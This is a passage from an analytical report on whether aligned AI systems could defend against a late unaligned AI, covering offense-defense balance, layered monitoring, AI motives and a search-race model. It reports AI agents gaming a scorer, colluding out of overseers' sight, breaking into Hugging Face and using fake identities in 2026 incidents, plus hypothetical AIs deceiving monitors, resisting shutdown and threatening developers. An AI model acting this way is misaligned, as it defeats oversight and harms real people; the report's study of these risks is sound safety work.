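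Christiano thinks that today's decisions affect the long-run future mostly by changing how much weight different preferences carry, though he names extinction as an exception. He was asking who would control the future, and a temporary collapse might matter little to that, but Bostrom's threshold for devastation concerns the collapse itself. The aligned AIs that came first could keep 99 per cent of influence over the next million years and still fail to prevent a billion deaths in the first year.

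### Other ways in which copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, several of which are relevant to a small, destructive opponent. He considers alignment failure the most important, but the incumbents in this scenario have already avoided it.

Human fragility remains a disadvantage for aligned AIs. They need to keep people alive, partly because people have to work out what they want and tell their AIs. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could threaten to release a disease or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on, and aligned AIs could not make an equivalent threat. Christiano adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so unaligned AIs may be somewhat vulnerable too. People can also be persuaded, so if an AI does whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing that person's mind.

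Threats may work even if nobody carries them out. Christiano imagines that agents with 1 per cent of the world's influence threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. Suppose the incumbents value their 99 per cent at 99, half at 50 and a destroyed world at 0. If they think the threat is real with probability p, refusing is worth 99(1 − p), which is less than 50 once p is more than about 49 per cent. This calculation ignores the fact that giving in would encourage others to make the same threat, which is an important reason to refuse. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the problem is.

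A reckless agent can also take gambles that a careful one wouldn't, because it doesn't mind if the world is destroyed. Christiano doubts this matters much. He thinks it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident, though he says this depends on technology and could change.

People care about many things besides influence, and this affects the ratio of 99 to 1 more directly than the other items do. Christiano says that if an AI spends everything on gaining influence while humans spend a tenth of their resources on it, the AI could end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. The comparison can be worse for defence. If incumbents spend 1 per cent of their 99 units on protecting themselves, that is 0.99 units, slightly less than a latecomer that puts its whole unit into attack. They could raise their spending quickly once they recognized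 the danger, but the latecomer might already have acted by then. Their advantage therefore depends on how much they are willing to spend before an enemy is obvious.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised the further problem that an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, such as not letting it use a subtle strategy because they don't understand it well enough. Christiano replied that users need not approve each step and could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence that they can use later. That would help, but people would have to trust their AIs with a great deal of discretion, which they may be unwilling to do with dangerous technologies.

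Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to reason from. He also points out that a large majority can simply stop a minority from doing something harmful, which is better than copying it. Stopping the minority is the option that matters when a catastrophe is easy to cause.

### How capable does the defender have to be?

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post whose author calls it "not well argued for", proposes that an aligned AI must have broadly all the abilities of an unaligned AI to defend against it indefinitely without damaging humanity's prospects. It might need some of these abilities at a higher or lower level, and might need others as well. For example, a counter-terrorism officer has to be able to shoot, as a terrorist does, but also to track suspects.

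Aligned AIs that came first might be able to hold off a latecomer mainly because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A burglar looking for one unlocked window and a guard checking all of them both have to know where the windows are. Likewise, hackers and security professionals both need to understand operating systems and networks, and many could do each other's jobs. If this is right, nobody can rely on a weak AI to guard against a strong one.

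The post also gives a reason for doubt. A general countermeasure can rule out a whole category of weaknesses, so a defender may not have to find them one by one. The discussion below the post mentions the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. Its developers excluded large classes of attack through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the code behaves as specified. This takes quite different skills from breaking into a computer.

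The same discussion compares the thesis with strategy-stealing. If the thesis is true, the defending AI must be at least as capable as the attacker, and if strategy-stealing works, it need not be any more capable. If both hold, equal capability is necessary and sufficient for a successful defense, but the post's author suspects that neither is entirely right. General countermeasures might let less capable defenders succeed, while defenders who are equally capable and much richer could still fail to prevent a catastrophe that is easy to cause.

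The vulnerable world hypothesis is most plausible for the incumbents where no general countermeasure exists and they have to look for dangers one at a time. Because they came first, they may start out more capable than the latecomer, but they would have to keep that lead as the latecomer improved. They would also have AIs that could do everything they feared from the latecomer, and those AIs would have to stay secure and under the control of people who would not misuse them.

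### Layers of defence and the single weak domain

otto.barten and Martin examine the contest in more detail. They consider an AI that slowly gains a place in the economy and the armed forces before striking, and also a less capable one that gambles on a sudden assault soon after escaping from its developers. Their proposed defence combines protection in particular domains, such as computer networks and public health, with checks on AI systems and better support for human decision-makers. They call it a "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer has holes but the next layer covers some of them.

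A fictional example of layered defense involves LogiCore-7, a logistics AI that passes its developers' alignment tests despite having a hidden goal. It copies parts of itself onto other systems and breaks into warehouse controls, describing this as improved reliability. Network monitors detect unusual encrypted traffic, a separate monitoring system detects that the AI is using too much computing power, and human operators then isolate it. The story shows how the layers are meant to work together, but it isn't evidence that they would, because what the monitors detect is also made up.

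If each of three layers of defense misses one attack in ten, and the failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But the failures may not be independent, because an AI that can deceive its testers may also be good at deceiving monitors. If the first layer still misses one attack in ten, but the second and third each miss half of the attacks that reach them, one in 40 gets through.

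otto.barten and Martin then state a "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. This is close to true by definition, because a sufficient domain is one where a win is enough. What needs evidence is whether such a domain exists. They suggest that the ability to make an extraordinarily deadly biological weapon would plausibly qualify, and they rate biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, though they call their ratings speculative. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, from The Course Correct, goes further and calls it a misconception that there is an offense-defense balance at all. Certainly a favourable average would be little comfort if one domain were badly exposed.

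The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that rogue AIs could choose the form of attack that gives them the greatest advantage. Suppose defenders would stop 99.9 per cent of attempts in nine domains and 80 per cent in a tenth. A well-informed attacker would choose the tenth and have a 20 per cent chance of success, however much more the defenders spent on the other nine.

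However, an attack in one domain usually depends on success in others. A latecomer with the design for a weapon may still have to obtain materials, persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid notice while they work. The theorem therefore has an equally true counterpart. If every route to catastrophe includes a step that the defenders can reliably block, the attacker fails however strong it is elsewhere. Whether the defenders' weakness or the attacker's bottleneck decides the outcome depends on the technology. Real nuclear weapons have a bottleneck in fissile material, which the "easy nukes" scenario removes.

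Devastation is also an easier goal than takeover, because an AI would need only to do enough damage once, whereas to take over it would have to overcome the incumbents and then hold on to power. More domains may therefore be sufficient for devastation than for takeover, and an analysis of takeover could miss some of them.

### Does the law tie the defenders' hands?

otto.barten and Martin see a basic asymmetry in the law. A defensive AI works for people and organizations that must obey it, while a hostile AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire helpers. They go through several forms that a defensive AI might take. A private security company could protect its clients' systems but might have few legal options outside them. An AI police force could act only within its own country and after someone had broken the law. An army or security service could act abroad, at the risk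 of starting a war.

The owners of the dangerous system may also object. Some might want it to take over because they think it would run the world better, and others might not believe that it is dangerous. If the AI could prepare a takeover entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, the defenders might have no right to intervene until it was too late.

Having to obey the law is a real handicap for the defenders, but a smaller one than it first appears, because legal authority also lets governments inspect laboratories and seize computers with the cooperation of most of the population. A latecomer can ignore the law, but each theft or break-in may expose it and give the police grounds to act, so it might have to behave lawfully most of the time to stay hidden. Since the defenders include governments, they can also change the law. otto.barten and Martin accept that more permissive laws would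 help defensive AIs, but warn that such laws could be dangerous and hard to pass. Legislators would also have to pass them before an emergency. The law is likely to hamper the defenders most while the latecomer is quietly preparing, when intervention would do the most good.

### When the incumbents are not on the same side

The argument so far assumes that the incumbents act more or less as a team. Seth Herd's argument about solved alignment gives a reason to doubt this. He expects the first highly capable AIs to follow orders, because this is easier to achieve than giving them good values and because the people in charge of AI projects like power. A group that controls such an AI could in principle perform a "pivotal act", an action that prevents anyone else from building a rival AI. But if AI improves fairly slowly, the group would have to rely on means such as sabotaging other projects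 and then watching for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the group might not dare to make it.

Without a pivotal act, more and more people would own such AIs. Herd compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each has reason to attack before someone else does. An AI ordered to hide and take over could build factories in secret, underground if necessary. Herd notes that nuclear deterrence has held so far, but with only nine nuclear powers.

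Some commenters replied that Herd's premises conflict. If the first to attack wins, the first group to build such an AI should be able to stop the others, so a pivotal act can't be very difficult. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult, and that people might put off a bloody one until it became even bloodier. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. Others argued that every owner of such an AI would have superhuman advice, and that good advisers would warn against a winner-takes-all contest and look for a cooperative alternative.

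After this discussion, Herd added to his post that none of the suggestions seemed workable. He thought humanity could survive, though not indefinitely, with a handful of such AIs under the control of a few governments. He now hoped the danger would be obvious to the first people who talked to a superhuman AI. They might then declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, use their AI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely so that other governments would agree.

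In Taylor's argument, the 99 groups can be rivals, because each only has to protect its own share. But preventing a catastrophe that is easy to cause requires every group to refrain from causing one and to keep its AIs out of the wrong hands. The risk therefore grows with the number of groups. If each group independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.5 per cent with five groups and 9.5 per cent with 100.

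In *The AGI alignment tradeoff*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligned AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, because it does what its users want. A latecomer could therefore begin as one of the incumbents' own systems, if someone steals it or gives it a malicious order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid adding to the risk of misuse.

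Some people hope that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would defeat the bad ones because good people outnumber bad ones. Bengio answers that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee a well-behaved AI, and that even a large majority of good AIs might not find countermeasures in time. His example is an attacker who develops a biological weapon in secret and releases it at once, while the defenders are still looking for a cure. He thinks people should certainly try to develop such defences, but he doesn't count on superior numbers to make them work.

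## Would a late unaligned AI want to cause a catastrophe?

Even if a latecomer found a domain where attackers have the advantage, it would need a reason to attack. Bostrom can take the motive for granted in his Type-1 argument because among billions of people, somebody will want to destroy a city. A latecomer isn't a random member of humanity, so this argument says little about what it would want. ("Want" here means only that an AI reliably acts to bring something about, whether or not it feels anything.)

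### Many copies, few independent actors

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes blog essay, estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate is rough because it relies on a forecast of computing costs around 2036. A latecomer would have much less computing power, but even a hundred-thousandth as much would run several thousand copies.

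Unlike several thousand different people, these copies would probably all have the same motives. Suppose any newly trained AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to devastate civilization. Among 1,000 independently trained AIs, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Among 1,000 copies of one AI, the chance is only 0.1 per cent, but if one copy is willing, they probably all are. The average number of willing attackers is one in both cases. Copying therefore makes an attack less likely, but much larger if it happens.

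Real AIs would fall between these cases. Developers who use similar data and methods may produce AIs with the same fault, while copies of one AI can act differently in different circumstances.

A lack of skill is also less likely to stop an AI than a human group. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause a catastrophe but wasn't competent enough. Every copy of a capable AI has the same skills, so a willing AI could supply thousands of competent attackers at once.

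A late unaligned AI would get its motives from training rather than from the variety of human lives. Training might produce nothing like hatred or a desire for revenge, but it might also fail to produce the attachments that restrain almost all people. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million therefore cannot be used to estimate how many AIs would be dangerous. Almost none or almost all of them could be, depending on which motives training tends to produce.

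### Destroying what it depends on

An AI needs electricity, chips and, for now, people to maintain its hardware. A catastrophe that killed a billion people or halved world output would put these at risk. A latecomer that needs to keep running to achieve its goal therefore has a strong reason to avoid causing one. Cold Takes predicts that hostile AIs will behave themselves most of the time while they wait for a chance to win, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail.

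This restraint lasts only as long as the dependence does. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AIs recruit human allies to rent property for them, then build their own servers and factories there. If robots could keep these running, the AIs could survive the collapse of the wider economy. They might then attack because they expected the incumbents to find and destroy them otherwise.

The logic is the same as in Bostrom's "safe first strike", a Type-2a vulnerability, because an ordinary interest in survival is enough to make attacking attractive. Bostrom mostly has states in mind here, but a latecomer with a destructive enough weapon would also be a powerful actor. A first strike would be destructive, but disabling the incumbents' ability to respond might do less damage than Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation requires.

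A latecomer that expects its developers to shut it down may not be able to wait. Suppose an immediate attack would give it a 5 per cent chance of achieving its goal. It should wait if waiting would give it a 50 per cent chance, but attack if it expects to be discovered soon and waiting would give it only a 1 per cent chance. An AI whose developers plan to replace it within months could face the same choice. A weak latecomer might therefore act sooner than a strong one.

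But the AI could gamble without causing mass death. It could copy itself to other computers and hide, which is also risky, or it could threaten its developers. It would have a reason to cause devastation only if nothing less destructive would prevent the shutdown. This too resembles Type-2a, since the AI's situation creates the incentive and its goal could be ordinary. The incumbents could also make gambling less attractive by offering the AI a tenth of what it wanted in return for giving itself up. That would be better for the AI than a 5 per cent chance of getting everything, provided that it believed the offer.

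### Threatening without attacking

An AI that wants money, computing power or freedom from interference may need only a credible threat, and carrying it out would destroy much of what the AI hoped to gain. Bostrom notes that hackers have already disabled city services to demand payment, but he expects far fewer people to be willing to threaten a nuclear attack. But extortion doesn't require unusual values, so if the gains were large enough to tempt most AIs able to try it, the vulnerability would be closer to Type-2a.

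Such a threat is harder to believe from an AI that depends on the human economy, because it would be threatening its own power supply. The AI might try to convince people by carrying out a smaller attack first, or by setting up a weapon that would go off unless it kept intervening. The second method could cause a catastrophe by accident. If the weapon had a 1 per cent chance of going off by accident each year, it would probably do so within about 70 years. With ten such weapons, at least one would probably go off within about seven years.

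Threats could also be purely defensive. Cold Takes suggests that AIs with their own territory might acquire enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack, as many small countries have done. Such an AI might never use its weapons, but the world would still depend on its restraint.

### When a person supplies the motive

An AI directed by someone from the apocalyptic residual needs no destructive goal of its own, because it only has to obey. It counts as unaligned if its legitimate principals would reject what it is doing, as when somebody steals it or retrains an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public). The person directing it wants the destruction itself, so only actual devastation would achieve their aim.

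This motive fits Bostrom's Type-1 argument more closely than the others do. If one in a thousand of the 8,000 people in his estimated residual gained control of a sufficiently capable AI, eight people would each have as many expert assistants as their computers could run. The AI's dependence on power stations would offer little protection, since its owner wouldn't mind losing them. The argument doesn't depend on how training affects an AI's goals, because people with these motives already exist.

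### Disaster as a side effect

An AI might also cause a catastrophe while pursuing something else, because its goal gives no weight to the damage. In that case the devastation would actually happen, and threatening it would serve no purpose.

A catastrophe caused by a late unaligned AI looks like an accident, but it doesn't quite fit Bostrom's Type-0. In a Type-0 vulnerability, even well-coordinated people would decide to use a technology after ordinary scrutiny, wrongly believing that its benefits outweighed its costs. That describes developers who had good reason to think their AI was safe, but an AI that foresees the harm and carries on is closer to Type-1 because its values are so unusual. If a great many AIs each did a little damage for some ordinary gain, the result would be Type-2b.

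Bostrom treats the race to build superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability, but the race concerns the developers' motives rather than the AI's. He illustrates the problem with an alternative history of the Manhattan Project, in which scientists calculate a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere and need another ten years to settle the question. They would like to wait, but they might go ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A race between AI developers could likewise explain why an unaligned latecomer exists, but not what it would do.

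### Halving the number of attackers

Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent rests on a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each tenfold range of possible values. The same prior can be applied to unaligned AIs. Suppose a new technology lets each attacker kill somewhere between 1 million and 8 billion people, with this kind of uncertainty. The number of attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion people then has a log-uniform distribution too. It is 1,200 if each kills a million, and one is more than enough if each can kill everybody. For n successful attackers, where n is between 1 and 1,200, the chance that they reach the threshold is:

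P(n) = ln(n × 8/1.2) / ln(8,000)

Halving n always lowers this chance by ln 2 / ln 8,000, or 7.7 percentage points, so each successive halving removes a larger share of the remaining risk.

| Successful attackers | Chance of at least 1.2 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| 400 | 88% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 0 | 0% |

Cutting the number of attackers from 400 to 200 removes about 9 per cent of the risk, which agrees with Bostrom's estimate, while cutting it from four to two removes about 21 per cent. So if there are only a few unaligned AIs and each counts as one attacker, halving their number helps more than halving the human residual. But even one remaining AI leaves a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe.

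The number of independent AIs can be a poor measure of the danger if each AI can run many copies of itself. Suppose each AI can run 1,000 copies, and each copy can carry out a separate attack. Four AIs then amount to 4,000 attackers and two amount to 2,000. Both numbers are above 1,200, so halving the number of AIs achieves nothing under these assumptions. Even one AI with 1,000 copies has a 98 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. The percentages are too high for most realistic cases, because the calculation assumes that every attack succeeds and that the copies don't get in each other's way.

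### Is it easier to align every AI than to change every person?

Bostrom generally expects little from changing people's motives, but he is more hopeful when only a small, identifiable group can use a dangerous technology. For example, if a dangerous biological technique at first required a particular kind of laboratory, carefully screening job applicants could reduce the risk for several years.

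Advanced AI could start out in a similar position if only a few companies can train it. Those companies can test an AI before releasing it and retrain it if they find a fault, and the correction then applies to every new copy, whereas nobody can test and correct 8 billion people this way.

When there are few AIs, making each one safer greatly reduces the chance that at least one is unaligned. If ten independently trained AIs each have a 2 per cent chance of being unaligned, the chance that at least one is unaligned is about 18 per cent. Halving the chance for each AI reduces this to just under 10 per cent. With 1,000 AIs, however, the chance is above 99.99 per cent both before and after the halving.

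Developers also have to recognize a fault before they can correct it, and an AI might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Some people won't want their AI to be aligned. Once members of the apocalyptic residual can train or modify capable AIs, better alignment methods won't help unless something forces them to use them. So while only a few cooperative developers can build capable AIs, aligning every AI is more feasible than changing every person. After that, aligning every AI depends on controlling what people do with AI, which brings back most of the original problem.

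### What the incidents of 2026 show about motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents exercises from a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of data. The test's developers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to break into that way.

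Some agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent. In this classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer (the program that would grade them) or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

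The agents had already found a way to produce the secret strings without completing the exercises. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that this took the agents less than four hours. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a real company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up, as far as METR could tell.

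About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased model. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. This supports the idea that copies of one AI can act together on a large scale, though they also argued and interfered with each other's work. Their cooperation might be a result of their training, which a researcher told METR had included collaboration in certain cases.

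Some agents also got information for the others by taking risks that would probably make them fail their own exercises. Organizers often recruited agents that had little computing budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances. One such agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is a small-scale example of an AI gambling because it has little to lose, although only a test score was at stake.

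The agents often recognized that they were breaking the rules, but this seldom stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but continued using stolen credentials. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have been willing to do something much worse. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but could not rule it out.

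The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises with seven models. In 10 of the runs, about 8 per cent, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not all independent cases. In the most serious episode, an agent created fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

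AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its exercise. In some runs, a configuration error led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the 8 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. AISI was unsure whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

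These incidents best support the possibility that a latecomer would cause harm as a side effect of pursuing something else. Neither investigation reported an agent that wanted destruction for its own sake or threatened a catastrophe to get its way. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, another investigator calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That seems a fair description of how readily the agents broke into a real company for a test score. The attack is much weaker evidence that they would have accepted a billion deaths to get that score, since nothing in their exercises gave them a reason to consider it.

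## Who would find a dangerous option first, and could it be closed in time?

A latecomer that is willing to cause a catastrophe still has to find a way to do it. If the incumbents find the same method first and build a defence, the latecomer's discovery is useless. The two sides are therefore in a race, and a simple mathematical model can show which of the incumbents' advantages matter most. The model below is an illustration original to this report, and its numbers are not forecasts.

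### A race with four quantities

Imagine one dangerous option that nobody has found yet, such as a flaw in software that most power stations use. The outcome of the race depends on four quantities:

- The lead time, L, is the number of years between the incumbents becoming able to find such options and the latecomer becoming able to.
- The closing time, C, is the number of years the incumbents need, once they have found the option, to get a defence in place everywhere that needs one.
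- The incumbents' search rate, d, measures how quickly they find a given option. At a rate of 10 a year, they take a tenth of a year on average.
- The latecomer's search rate, a, works the same way, but its search begins only when the lead time is over.

The model assumes that someone who has searched for a month without success is no closer to finding the option than on the first day. Search times therefore follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of having found nothing after t years at rate r is e^(−rt). The model is used to calculate q, the chance that the latecomer finds the option while it is still open.

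Suppose first that the lead is at least as long as the closing time. If the incumbents find the option within the first L − C years, they finish the defence before the latecomer has begun to search. The chance that they don't is e^(−d(L − C)). From then on the race is level, because a discovery that the incumbents make a month later closes the option a month after the latecomer's search begins. The latecomer wins a level race with a probability equal to its share of the combined search rate, a/(a + d). Multiplying the two probabilities gives:

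q = e^(−d(L − C)) × a/(a + d)

If the lead is shorter than the closing time, the latecomer has a free run of C − L years, in which the defence could not be ready even if the incumbents had found the option on their first day. The chance that the latecomer finds nothing during this period is e^(−a(C − L)). The race is level after that, and the incumbents win it with probability d/(a + d). They need both of these things to happen, so:

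q = 1 − e^(−a(C − L)) × d/(a + d)

### Quick defences and slow ones

Suppose the incumbents search ten times as fast as the latecomer (d = 10, a = 1) and have a lead of half a year. If a defence takes 0.1 years (about five weeks), q is e^(−4) × 1/11, or about 0.2 per cent. With 20 independent options of this kind, the latecomer has about a 3.3 per cent chance of finding at least one still open.

If a defence takes three years, q is 1 − e^(−2.5) × 10/11, or about 92.5 per cent for a single option. The incumbents still find the option in five weeks on average, and the latecomer still needs a year and a half, counting the lead, but the defence is ready only after a little over three years.

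| Closing time | Incumbents search 10 times as fast, lead of 0.5 years | Incumbents search 100 times as fast, lead of 0.5 years | Incumbents search 10 times as fast, lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 years | 9.1% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 1 year | 44.9% | 39.9% | under 0.1% |
| 3 years | 92.5% | 91.9% | 66.6% |
| No defence exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

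When defences take three years, incumbents who search ten times faster lower the risk by less than one percentage point. Even if they found every option instantly, the risk would be about 92 per cent. A longer lead helps much more, and a lead of three and a half years would bring the risk below 0.1 per cent. If no defence exists, a latecomer that keeps searching will eventually succeed, regardless of what its rivals know.

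The incumbents' most obvious advantage, the number of AIs they can run, mainly speeds up the search for dangerous options. Closing an option may depend on factories, laws, or millions of people installing something. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attackers who exploit an existing weakness usually need less planning and coordination than defenders who have to protect everything. Defenders also have to keep adapting to new threats and get many organisations to cooperate. All of this adds to the time needed to close an option, and extra computing power may do little to reduce it.

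### Where the model is too simple

The model treats the two searches as independent, but AIs that learned from similar data may search in similar ways. That would mostly help the incumbents, because the latecomer would keep finding options they had already found. The danger would come from the incumbents' blind spots, the options that they would never think of but the latecomer would. If these made up 5 per cent of the options in the quick-defence case, the risk for an average option would rise from 0.2 to about 5 per cent, and the risk over 20 options from 3.3 to about 65 per cent. Nearly all of that risk would come from the blind spots, and searching faster in the same way would not remove them. Incumbents could reduce them by using several AIs with different kinds of training.

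Some options are harder for everyone to find. If both sides take ten times as long to find one, the risk in the quick-defence case rises from 0.2 to about 6 per cent, because half a year is no longer enough for the incumbents to search thoroughly before the latecomer arrives. In the slow-defence case, the risk falls from 92.5 to about 29 per cent, because the latecomer will probably find nothing between its arrival and the defence being ready. A short lead therefore helps most against options that are easy to find, and slow defences are more likely to be ready in time against those that are hard to find.

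After finding a method, the latecomer also needs time to prepare an attack. It might have to buy equipment, recruit helpers or test what it has made. In the model, this preparation time has the same effect as a longer lead, because the defence only has to be ready before the attack. If preparation takes two and a half years, the risk in the slow-defence case drops from 92.5 to 9.1 per cent. Controls on scarce materials could therefore reduce the risk more than a large improvement in the incumbents' search, even if they only delayed an attacker.

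Incumbents might also stop the latecomer itself. Suppose they find and shut down such an AI after about six weeks of searching on average, with the same no-memory assumption. The latecomer then has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a given option first, even if no defence exists. With five independent latecomers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 per cent. So interference can work where defences can't, but the incumbents have to continue it for as long as new latecomers appear, and they must be able to detect an AI that is trying to hide.

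Finally, a defence may be partial. If the latecomer could try only once, a stopgap that took five weeks and stopped half of all attacks would roughly halve the risk in the slow-defence case, to about 46 per cent, and one that stopped 95 per cent would cut it to about 5 per cent. A latecomer that could try repeatedly would eventually get past either. A partial defence could also help by making an attack less deadly. If it cut deaths from a billion and a half to a hundred million, the attack would still be horrifying but would fall below Bostrom's threshold for deaths.

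### Why a lead exists and why it does not last

Lead time has so far been an assumption. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why rich developers tend to have a lead and why others later reach the same level. Training an AI to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

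Cheaper training lets more people afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and gives each developer better performance for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, none of whom can yet train an AI with some dangerous ability. As training becomes more efficient, the large company reaches the ability first, then the medium-sized company, and finally the individual, by which time the large company has moved on to something better.

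The incumbents may therefore stay ahead for good, even though each ability still spreads. Their lead is valuable because stronger AIs can look for weaknesses that weaker ones are about to exploit. But an AI that can cause a catastrophe is still dangerous after a better one appears. Pilz and colleagues say that some fields, including biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that even superior AIs could not defend against them adequately.

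Incumbents can also lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is little left to improve and latecomers can catch up. If finding dangerous options had a similar ceiling, the latecomer's AI might eventually be as good at it as the incumbents' AIs. The incumbents could still search faster by running far more copies, but the extra copies would not shorten any step that depends on people or factories.

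Large developers have lengthened their lead by increasing their spending faster than others and by no longer publishing many of their methods. Pilz and colleagues add that the lead could shrink if the leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities. Incumbents that became trustworthy by being careful may therefore have a shorter lead.

### Measuring the lead

The best current evidence compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It combined results from many tests into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model had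 not been significantly better.

This is a lenient test of whether a model has caught up. If the open-weight model's own score had to exceed the earlier leader's, the average lag would be six months. The same organisation's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap could be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But private testers may have to use outside companies to host open-weight models, and poor hosting could make these models look worse than they are.

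The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that the usual comparisons test every model with the same simple tools, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate ones. A four-month figure is therefore only a rough guide to how soon someone could do a particular dangerous thing.

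Increasing the lead from four months to eight can matter a great deal or hardly at all. It lowers the risk from about 0.9 to 0.03 per cent in the quick-defence case, but only from 94 to 91 per cent in the slow-defence case.

A model's release date also only approximates when a latecomer starts searching. Someone might need months to retrain the model for a harmful purpose, which would add to the incumbents' lead. Theft could remove that lead, because the thief would have the incumbents' AI. If both sides began searching on the same day, the risk in the quick-defence case would be about 18 per cent, roughly a hundred times the original figure. Good security around the incumbents' AIs may therefore reduce the risk as much as a large advantage in computing power would.

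### How fast does a given ability become cheaper?

If nobody released or stole a suitable AI, the latecomer's makers would have to train one. With a hundredth of the computing power that the incumbents had used, they would have to wait until better methods made training a hundred times more efficient. How long this would take is disputed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing power needed to train an AI of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They first measured how much extra computing power improves capability by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which Meta had trained with the same methods and data. They then attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. But they had only three suitable families, with four models in each, and the estimate depends heavily on which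 family they use. One family suggests a fourfold fall each year and another a twentyfold fall. Their full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher estimates, using a more direct method. For each level of capability, the author found the models that reached it with the least computing power and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The minimum fell sixtyfold a year by one way of averaging the results and sixteenfold by another. After considering other evidence, the author settled on about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

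The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Catching up with an existing AI can be easier than building the first one, because developers can train on its outputs and already know that the goal is possible. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to have been trained on other models' outputs, while MIRI included them. MIRI's question is more relevant here, because a latecomer would be catching up and would use any help it could get.

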